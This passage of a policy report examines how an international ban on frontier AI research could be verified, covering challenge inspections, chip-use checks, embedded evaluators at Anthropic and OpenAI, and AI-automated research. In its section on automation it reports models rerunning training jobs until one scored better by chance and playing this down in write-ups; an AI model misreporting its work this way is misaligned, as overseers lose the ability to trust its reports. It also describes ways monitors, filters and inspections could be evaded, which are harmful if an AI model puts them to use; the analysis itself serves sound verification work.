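This doesn't mean the tests work well. Scher cites a 2003 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which found that the scientific community had not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools. That doesn't seem to have changed much, as Baker and colleagues still treated more reliable lie detection as hypothetical in 2025.

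Screening is especially difficult because most of the people tested are innocent. Suppose, hypothetically, that verifiers test 5,000 researchers, 20 of whom belong to covert projects, with a lie detector that flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 of the 20 guilty researchers and 498 innocent ones, so about 97% of those flagged would be innocent. A government could also test recruits on the same kind of machine beforehand and choose those who passed.

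Scher argues that even a weak signal could be useful if it only prompted further investigation. In the example, verifiers would have 514 people to investigate instead of 5,000, and the 514 would include most of the guilty ones. That would be a real gain if the device worked as well as the example assumes and nobody lost a job or went to prison because of a test result. Scher would fund research into better devices, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because of the potential for abuse. A government with a reliable lie detector could use it on dissidents as easily as on AI researchers.

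### Search warrants and challenge inspections

Scher proposes that verifiers confirm leads using international search warrants for homes, offices, files and computers. Even a careful team will probably keep notes, code and experimental results, because research is difficult to do entirely from memory. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. This would stop a government from quietly ignoring evidence against itself and limit foreign inspectors from searching without specific grounds.

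The nearest precedent is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any member may request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

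The two AI drafts copy the idea but change who decides.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's role | Three-quarters must vote to stop an inspection | All members must agree to start one | A majority must agree to start one |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection | 24 hours after the agency calls for an inspection |
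| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search them | Officials may search them | Officials may search them |
| Yearly limit per country | None | 20 | 20 |

MIRI's Article X looks like a serious mistake because it doesn't exclude the accused country from the decision. The United States or China could use its council seat to veto an inspection of its own secret project. A veto would look suspicious, but an honest government might also use one to protect a military site. Article X in *If Anyone Builds It* prevents a single country from vetoing an inspection by requiring only a majority, though the chemical weapons rule is even stronger.

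Both AI drafts improve on the convention's timetable. *Part X*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, then allows the host up to 108 hours to let them into the site. With the minimum notice, the host has up to five days to prepare. Under the maximum timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), an inspection ends eight days after the team arrives.

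Five days may be acceptable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, since they can watch the exits and sample air, soil and surfaces. Evidence of research can be removed much faster. The convention also lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing forbidden. In an AI inspection, the papers and computers would be most of the evidence. Searching people as they leave is sensible, but it won't stop anyone from deleting files or sending them elsewhere over a network. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the chips, because someone would have to carry them out.

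The limit of 20 inspections a year means verifiers need good leads. If a country had 1,000 buildings that could plausibly hold a small hidden cluster, visiting them all would take 50 years. The limit protects countries from harassment, and 20 inspections should be enough if intelligence agencies can usually narrow a suspicion to a few addresses.

No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry one out, confirmed this in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have asked for other kinds of investigation, including in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested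 a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

A government may understandably hesitate to request an inspection. It has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which might expose a source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim vindication, even if it moved the evidence in time. But if no government ever requests an inspection, the right to do so may stop deterring violations, and there will be no record for estimating how often inspections would find a real one.

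Members have also fallen behind on practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for the inspection team. Another 20 had given no usable answer about visas. An inspection that has to begin within 24 hours could easily fail because of gaps like these. An AI agency could hold regular practice inspections at declared sites, which would expose such problems early and make a real request seem less like an accusation.

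A government with a secret laboratory might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country that won't cooperate is breaking the rules, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The government would then have to choose between openly breaching the agreement and admitting inspectors after a day spent hurriedly removing evidence.

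## How could research be checked in declared laboratories?

A company can't easily turn inspectors away from a declared laboratory, because under the MIRI draft it would lose the use of its chips. But permitted and banned work look alike. After an agreement, OpenAI or DeepSeek could still run existing models for customers and do controlled research, with the same staff, code and chips they previously used to build better models. Inspectors would have to spot a banned project among hundreds of lawful ones.

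### Auditors, code review and signatures

Scher suggests that the verification authority station full-time auditors in these companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a good precedent, having kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Someone who is there every day learns what normal work looks like and can ask about anything odd the same day. But unusual activity is harder to spot in a research laboratory, which is supposed to do new things, than in a power plant, which does roughly the same thing every day. The laboratory would also like to hire any auditor who can recognise an important new training method.

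A few auditors couldn't read everything a large company writes, so Scher expects automated methods to work best. An AI system would scan the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings about compliance, such as a file that contains a new training algorithm. Human inspectors wouldn't see the rest, which would protect trade secrets. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs and security holes.

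The reviewing system might be bad at the job, though, or the company might trick it. Inspectors also need to know that the system has seen all the code. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger, in which a company records its code for later audit. This would stop the company from rewriting its records once inspectors became suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal code the company hadn't entered. Inspectors could look for missing code by comparing the ledger with the jobs that the company's chips had run.

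Pre-registration would require a laboratory to file its research plans before starting work. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. If inspectors found a banned project that a company had never registered, the company also couldn't plausibly claim that it misread the rules, because someone would have corrected it had it registered the project. Pre-registration would do little about research with surprising results, such as an interpretability project that turns out to make training cheaper. The rules would need to specify what a team must do when that happens.

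The cheapest measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement every few months that the company is not doing or planning restricted research. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports in this way, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent cheat, who could choose signatories unaware of the research.

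It would help if inspectors chose the signatories at random. Suppose 40 of a company's 2,000 employees work on a banned project, and five employees sign a statement each quarter. The chance that at least one signatory works on the project would be 10% each quarter and 70% over three years. That person would have to choose between lying, which would be a crime, and talking to the inspectors.

### One training job and the approved list

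The MIRI draft's list of approved methods gives inspectors something more definite to check. Suppose a medical software company wants to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

This is above 10²² FLOP, so the company must report the job in advance and get approval. On 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed, the training would take about 34 hours. The company submits its code, its data and its estimate of the FLOP, and reviewers compare each part with what they already know. The results might look like this:

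| Part of the job | Result of the review |
|---|---|
| Network design | A standard transformer, on the list |
| Total operations | Matches the company's estimate |
| Data | Medical records and general text, as declared |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | Not on the list |

The unfamiliar rule is evidence of banned research but not proof, because the company may have invented the rule before the ban and kept it secret, or made a harmless change that the list doesn't describe. Inspectors would ask to see the experiments behind it. Developing a useful new method normally produces records of comparisons with older ones, and those comparisons have to run on chips. If the logs from the company's declared chips show no such experiments, inspectors should consider whether the company ran them on undeclared chips.

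Companies would presumably claim that many unfamiliar methods were secrets they had developed before the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement could require them to submit sealed descriptions of their unpublished methods when it took effect. Inspectors would open a description only if the method appeared in a training job.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips ran the approved code. Developers save snapshots of a model as it trains, so inspectors could rerun the stretch of training between two neighbouring snapshots and see whether they get the same result. If the company had falsified a tenth of the stretches, checking 29 at random would expose it about 95% of the time. For a job with 1,000 stretches, that would mean repeating about 3% of the work.

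Scher thinks this review of training methods is especially valuable because it could keep covert projects from using monitored chips to scale up their discoveries. The list adds protection below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, where a covert project might disguise a test of its ideas as an ordinary medical model. A test that takes a few days on a large monitored cluster could take a small hidden team a year. Many promising ideas fail at scale, so losing access to large clusters would seriously handicap a covert project.

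It would be less of a handicap for a government with 10,000 hidden chips of its own. The review also misses any job below 10²² FLOP, and about half the innovations in Barnett's study took less than 10²¹ FLOP to develop.

Code review can also miss some discoveries. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, like the one in Gundlach and colleagues' study, would change only two numbers in the submitted code, and every technique would still be on the list. Better training data could also get through. Scher suggests reviewing the data too, for example by limiting how much of it AI systems may write. But methods for proving which data went into a model aren't ready to use, and it's hard to define which improvements in data to forbid.

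### What are the other chips doing?

Most monitored chips would be running existing models for customers. Chip-use verification would have to show that they weren't secretly training new models. Plan A proposes several ways to do this, but those who have studied them in detail have found problems with each.

One approach is to limit the speed of the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. During training, racks keep exchanging large updates to the model, whereas a rack that answers customers' questions mostly sends text. By one rough estimate, answering questions takes only a few megabytes a second. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day.

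Developers can get around a limit on data transfer by compressing training updates and sending them less often. Extrapolation from a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way suggests that the limit might make training only about ten times slower. Nobody knows how well this method works in the largest data centres, since the project that trained that model linked only about 20 groups of chips. The limit would also hinder lawful services that handle video.

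Inspectors could also wipe the racks' memory regularly, so that a hidden training run would keep losing its progress. In an early test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

The most thorough check is to replay samples of past work. Devices on the network cables record everything that enters and leaves a rack. Inspectors pick some of these records at random, repeat the calculations on a separate computer and compare the answers. This works only if the chips give exactly the same answer every time they run a calculation. One AI company found that ensuring this slowed its chips by about 5%. Sampling limits how much work inspectors must repeat. If they replay one calculation in a thousand, a cheat could run about a thousand false ones, on average, before being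 caught.

A matching answer shows that the declared program ran, but that program might be a disguised way to train a model. Reading the code may not settle this, because programmers can make code very hard to understand, and no method can correctly classify every program. Limiting how much data each calculation may start from is a promising alternative. A model needs about two megabytes of input to answer even a very long question, while one step in training a very large model needs 10 to 20 terabytes of saved information, so a strict enough limit would make training impractical whatever the code looked like.

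People also disagree about who should supply the replay computer. Inspectors would trust their own machine, but the data centre's owner would worry about what data it sent out. If its outside connection were limited to a thousand bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds.

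If the owner supplies the machine, the secrets are safer but inspectors have less reason to trust the results. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private information in it, might satisfy both sides. In tests on tiny models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation. Checking only a very small sample might make the proofs practical, but the person who suggested this later raised an estimate of how much data a cheat could smuggle out, from gigabytes to tens of terabytes.

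Power measurements are simpler but easier to fake. Someone asked an AI model to arrange a real training job so that its power use over time traced the outline of a reclining man, and the model did this reasonably well. A government could presumably make the power use of training look like that of ordinary customer traffic.

All of these checks are aimed at large training runs. They would have to be much more thorough to enforce a research ban, because a research experiment can use so little compute that a system that reliably prevented large training runs could miss an entire research programme. At 40% utilization, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in 25 seconds. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of its work over a year, the remaining 0.1% would still be enough for about 1,250 experiments of that size.

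Scher suggests using automated classifiers to look for restricted experiments, based on data such as power draw, memory use and who is running the job. The classifiers could be fairly good at telling training from inference, but Scher acknowledges that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way.

Inspectors could also monitor inference, using classifiers to flag user requests, tool use and model answers that looked like restricted research. AI companies already do this for other prohibited uses, so Scher thinks extending it to AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to outsiders that every conversation had been checked. Users might also disguise their requests, as they already do to evade existing filters. And because running a model takes few chips, Scher would have high confidence in this method only if it covered virtually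 every relevant cluster.

### Inspect now or wait for better technology?

Much of this technology is meant to let inspectors check a company without learning its secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that governments don't need to wait for it. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would let each other's inspectors into their leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around, question employees, and read (but not change) company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

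According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Setting up inspections might therefore require little more than giving inspectors accounts. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the records, starting with the jobs that used the most compute.

People who would rather wait argue that neither country would accept inspections that exposed its trade secrets. They also think the technology for protecting those secrets can't yet withstand a government determined to defeat it, for example by faking a chip's workload or extracting its secret keys. On this view, it may take years of engineering before a slowdown can be verified.

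The commentary replies that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company Slack, and a government can bribe insiders or hack the network. Inspectors from a rival country would therefore learn little that their government couldn't steal.

This is only partly convincing. Spies get some of a company's secrets, often late, while an inspector with an account could read all of them at once, including which ideas had failed. Under a research ban, the main danger is that the inspectors' own government is running a covert project and would use those secrets in it. The danger should shrink if development really halts, because the companies would stop making new discoveries. It would be greater under the slowdown discussed in AI Frontiers, in which companies continue some kinds of development.

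The argument about readiness is stronger, at least for private companies. If managers obey the rules, a few employees would find it very hard to run a large unauthorised training job while inspectors could see the logs. But a company's logs contain only what the company chooses to record. A government that controlled the laboratory could keep banned work out of the official logs by doing it on other machines. AI Frontiers proposes looking for those machines mainly by counting chips, but a count would probably miss a small share of the chips.

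The commentary also compares whole-lab inspection with American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand. Counting warheads is much easier than reading a research log and deciding whether an experiment was forbidden. Still, inspectors could be useful without being perfect, and the two approaches can be combined. AI Frontiers expects human inspectors to allow time for developing better technology, which could then replace the most intrusive parts of their work. That order seems sensible, if governments would accept the inspectors at all.

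### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun letting outsiders work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

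Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in certain predefined categories, but it also decides what belongs in them.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised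 by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

That is a wide range after half a person-year of work inside a cooperative company. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would be looking for particular projects and wouldn't need to measure the overall pace. But a company hiding something would be much less helpful.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR was free to say so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. The redactions didn't stop METR from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had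 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to trust METR on much of this. The Chinese government probably wouldn't trust American evaluators who said that an American company was obeying a treaty. It would want its own inspectors to see the evidence, but Anthropic would be less willing to show it to them than to anyone else.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has only six weeks to study a handful of models and selected safety tests. Transluce stresses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to "employee-like"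 access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match the access Anthropic had promised. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, though METR can set its own priorities within that run.

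Several of these limits would help a company hide violations of a research ban, though they may be tolerable in a voluntary safety review. If a company could choose which training run inspectors examined, it would choose a lawful one. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models inspectors would care about most. Apollo Research isn't allowed to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. In a treaty, a rule like that would let a company suppress an informant's report whenever inspectors couldn't find other evidence.

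Both groups did secure the right to tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A treaty should give inspectors the same right. A company could still refuse them access, but other governments would know what it had refused.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises the more basic objection that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

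A treaty could provide more inspectors and stop companies from expelling them. It would be harder to make the inspectors independent, because few people understand frontier AI research well enough to police it, and many of them have worked at the companies or have friends there. Inspectors sent by a rival government would have fewer of these ties, but they would have more reason to pass the companies' secrets to their own government.

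## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Interviews, informants and resident auditors can expose a covert project because people do the research. The project has to recruit scarce experts, and any of them might talk, vanish from public life or contradict a colleague. Research-capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of AI research, would remove much of this evidence. Most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but Scher argues that it will need only compute once AI systems are good enough.

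Using AI systems to do the research could make secrecy much easier. At the made-up leak rate of 0.02% per person per month, replacing all but ten of a project's 200 people with AI systems would cut its chance of exposure over four years from 85% to 9%. If the work also went twice as fast, the chance would fall to about 5%. Some of the ten would be technicians, because people would still have to install the chips and keep them cool.

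### Copied weights as a staff

Human experts take years to train, but anyone with an AI system's weights can start as many copies as their chips can run. Sending one terabyte of weights over a gigabit internet connection would take a little over two hours. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate by Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That would be about 100 agents for each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, or 1,600 on a cluster at the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. An agent able to do frontier research would probably need a larger model, so the real number would be lower, but even a few dozen agents working without rest would be a useful research staff.

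A project could also spread the copies over many small sites, because AI agents, unlike the chips in a large training run, need only an ordinary internet connection to exchange code and results.

Chips would then be the main remaining trace of a covert project. How many it needed would depend on whether experiments or researchers limited its progress, because extra AI researchers add little if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour has already helped to roughly double the pace of progress without a compute shortage preventing it. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage, though it could still slow research later. A shortage would presumably affect a covert project sooner than a company like Anthropic, which has far more chips.

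### Monitoring AI systems instead of people

Automating research would help inspectors in declared laboratories. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people the same way. If inspectors recorded everything an engineer read, wrote and said, the engineer would have good reason to object, and in many countries could go to court. A company can keep a complete record of an AI agent's work, including the experiments it considered and dropped, without the same intrusion on privacy. Inspectors could search those records every day.

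Monitoring AI use would still raise privacy concerns, because a classifier that scans all requests for restricted research would also scan medical questions and private letters. None of this monitoring works on undeclared chips. Automation therefore makes inspection easier in places inspectors can already enter but makes hidden projects harder to find. Since a cheating state can choose where to do its research, automation probably hurts verification more than it helps.

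### How far has automation come?

By late 2026, AI agents could do most of the engineering in AI research but still struggled with the rest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the AI model, and chips for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as conference submissions, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

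The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. When other AI systems reviewed their work and pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. The results weren't close to the standard for publication, though two papers are a very small sample and the graders knew that an AI had done the work.

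Epoch AI tested something closer to precursor research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better training method, with 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

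Both models also reran nearly identical training jobs until one scored better by chance, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned the human method from their training data but still couldn't match its results. A covert project relying on any of these models would still need experts to check the results, and those experts might reveal the project.

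Such attempts wouldn't need much hardware, though. On H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, 3,000 chip-hours would come to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Sixteen chips would finish the work in eight days.

Agents do better when a single number measures success. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of models the size of GPT-2. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found no fundamentally new method in its recent research runs, and the methods that worked best all resembled published ones. But combining known methods can still save compute, and the compute needed to train a model is a single number that an agent can try to reduce. AI could therefore help a covert project get by with fewer chips even before AI can run a whole research programme.

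### Is AI already speeding up research?

Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at roughly twice the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's estimate that the company's progress has about doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

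OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%.

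This shows that pretraining began improving faster, but not that AI was the reason. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce a similar bend in the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved greatly in other ways.

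On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out what models learn about coding and science from reinforcement learning. An automated researcher needs those skills, so the curves are a poor guide to how close AI is to being able to do research.

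Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research are also inconclusive. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple METR model, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP also notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. It seems reasonable to plan for a covert project that can already replace many of its engineers with AI and may be able to replace most of its scientists within a few years.

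### How a fixed chip threshold ages

A limit on unmonitored chips becomes less useful as each chip can do more research. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. According to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to $0.0004. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

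Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't affect a threshold measured in H100-equivalents. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If "six times as fast" compares rates of exponential decline, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Ignoring changes in profit margins, the remaining 8.5-fold fall would then come mostly from using less compute per answer.

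Suppose that running a useful team of AI researchers takes 10,000 H100s when an agreement begins. The table shows how many H100s the same team would need later if these trends continued.

| Years after the start | If needs fall 13-fold a year | If needs fall 8.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 770 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 59 | 140 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |

Even at the slower rate, the team would fit within the 16-chip limit after three years. The trend might not apply to research, because Epoch AI measured mathematics, science and games of skill. It should also slow under a ban, because much of the saving came from companies training new, cheaper models, which the MIRI draft would restrict. But a covert project might train such models itself.

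The price of using a model and the compute needed to train it can move in opposite directions. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and use takes about two. Suppose a model with 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens does as well on a test as one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model took 1.5 times as much compute to train, but using it takes a tenth as much compute per token.

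| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Use, per token | 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

The smaller model is ten times cheaper to use, even though it took 50% more compute to train. Developers often accept that trade because they train a model once and then use it billions of times. The price also depends on how many words a model writes before it answers and how much profit its owner takes.

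The compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a hidden cluster can run, while the compute needed to train one determines whether the cluster can produce a new model. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for training falls tenfold a year, which is close to the 13-fold figure for running a model, but a verification authority would still have to track both. It might need to lower its limits on training runs and unmonitored chips at different times.

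### Keeping research-capable AI from covert projects

The most direct solution is not to build AI that can do research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research. Because the data limit applies only to code's share of the data, a model could still train on a lot of code. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 8 billion parameters could train on about 21 trillion tokens, of which about a trillion could be code. The limit also wouldn't cover models that companies trained before it took effect.

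Tests cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because further training or better tools may bring out skills that the tests missed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. A developer could easily reach a banned level of capability before anyone knew.

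If research-capable AI already exists, governments can try to guard its weights so that a project with hidden chips but no capable model would still need human researchers. But Scher doubts that companies can keep weights safe from a well-resourced state. IFP recommends that American agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, governments become confident in their protections in time to resume development in January 2030, but the project lists as an open question whether anyone could know early on that such protections work. Security measures also can't protect weights that a company has already released, or stop a government from demanding a copy from a company in its own country.

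Another approach is to allow declared chips to run only approved models. Scher leans towards this because a list of forbidden models would miss new or altered ones, and a size limit would become outdated as small models improved. Developers could try to make a model eligible by filtering its training data, removing particular knowledge or training it to refuse restricted research, but none of these methods is robust yet. The chip would also have to prove which model it was running. Film and music companies have used similar digital locks to block unapproved uses, and people have often broken them. An approved-model list also would not restrict hidden chips.

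Even if a model's weights are well guarded, a covert project could copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The new model could be smaller and do much of the same work on fewer chips. A company can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training, but large legitimate customers may behave similarly, and a project could spread its requests over many accounts. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit how much capability a developer can gain through distillation, and IFP wants several American agencies to help companies counter it. Withholding research-capable AI from all customers would be safer, but it would sacrifice most of the AI's commercial value.

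Companies could also keep their training methods and practice tasks secret. Scher expects this to limit outsiders to what they could learn from the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. This secrecy would delay a covert project at first, but it wouldn't help verifiers determine whether the project had since caught up. All these measures would work better against private groups than against the governments of countries that already have leading AI companies.

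### Why an early agreement is easier to verify

AI that can do research is one of the main reasons MIRI wants an agreement soon. As long as human experts still drive progress, verifiers can concentrate on a fairly small number of people. MIRI guesses, with acknowledged uncertainty, that algorithms would improve at only a third of the current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Watching 500 people would be intrusive but possible, though it would achieve much less if a government could replace them with copies of a model.

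Delaying an agreement would give engineers time to develop better ways of checking declared chips. IFP proposes prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre for this purpose. But those tools wouldn't help verifiers find a hidden cluster, and meanwhile more chips would be in circulation and each could support more research. Governments willing to sign an agreement now could fund the engineering at the same time.

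Governments can stop a small number of companies from training research-capable AI before it exists, but once it does, they have to account for every copy of its weights. Nobody knows how long they have to act before then, though Scher thinks AI systems might be doing all of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

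## How did past weapons programmes stay hidden?

No AI agreement is in force, so the best evidence on how long governments can hide forbidden research comes from secret weapons programmes. Several lasted ten years or more, and some continued while inspectors were visiting the country. The record includes only programmes that were exposed or admitted to, so secrecy may be easier than it suggests.

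Foreign governments usually had some suspicion of secret weapons programmes. The RAND doctoral dissertation *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) studies Iraq, South Africa and India. In each case, American officials knew that the government wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far it had got. The dissertation argues that this was due partly to secrecy and partly to a coordinated deception by each government, which lasted years, involved thousands of people and confused American analysts. It proposes that analysts sort the signs they can observe, judge whether these fit a long-term deception, and use that judgement to decide where to look next.

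### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest of these programmes. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons work at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain's draft of the treaty had banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

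Scientists had lobbied for the expansion. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for genetic engineering only if it might produce weapons. AI researchers who lost their funding under a ban could make a similar argument to their governments.

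According to *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), more than 60,000 people worked on the programme to some degree by the late 1980s. About 32,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with 40 facilities. Alibek was its first deputy director.

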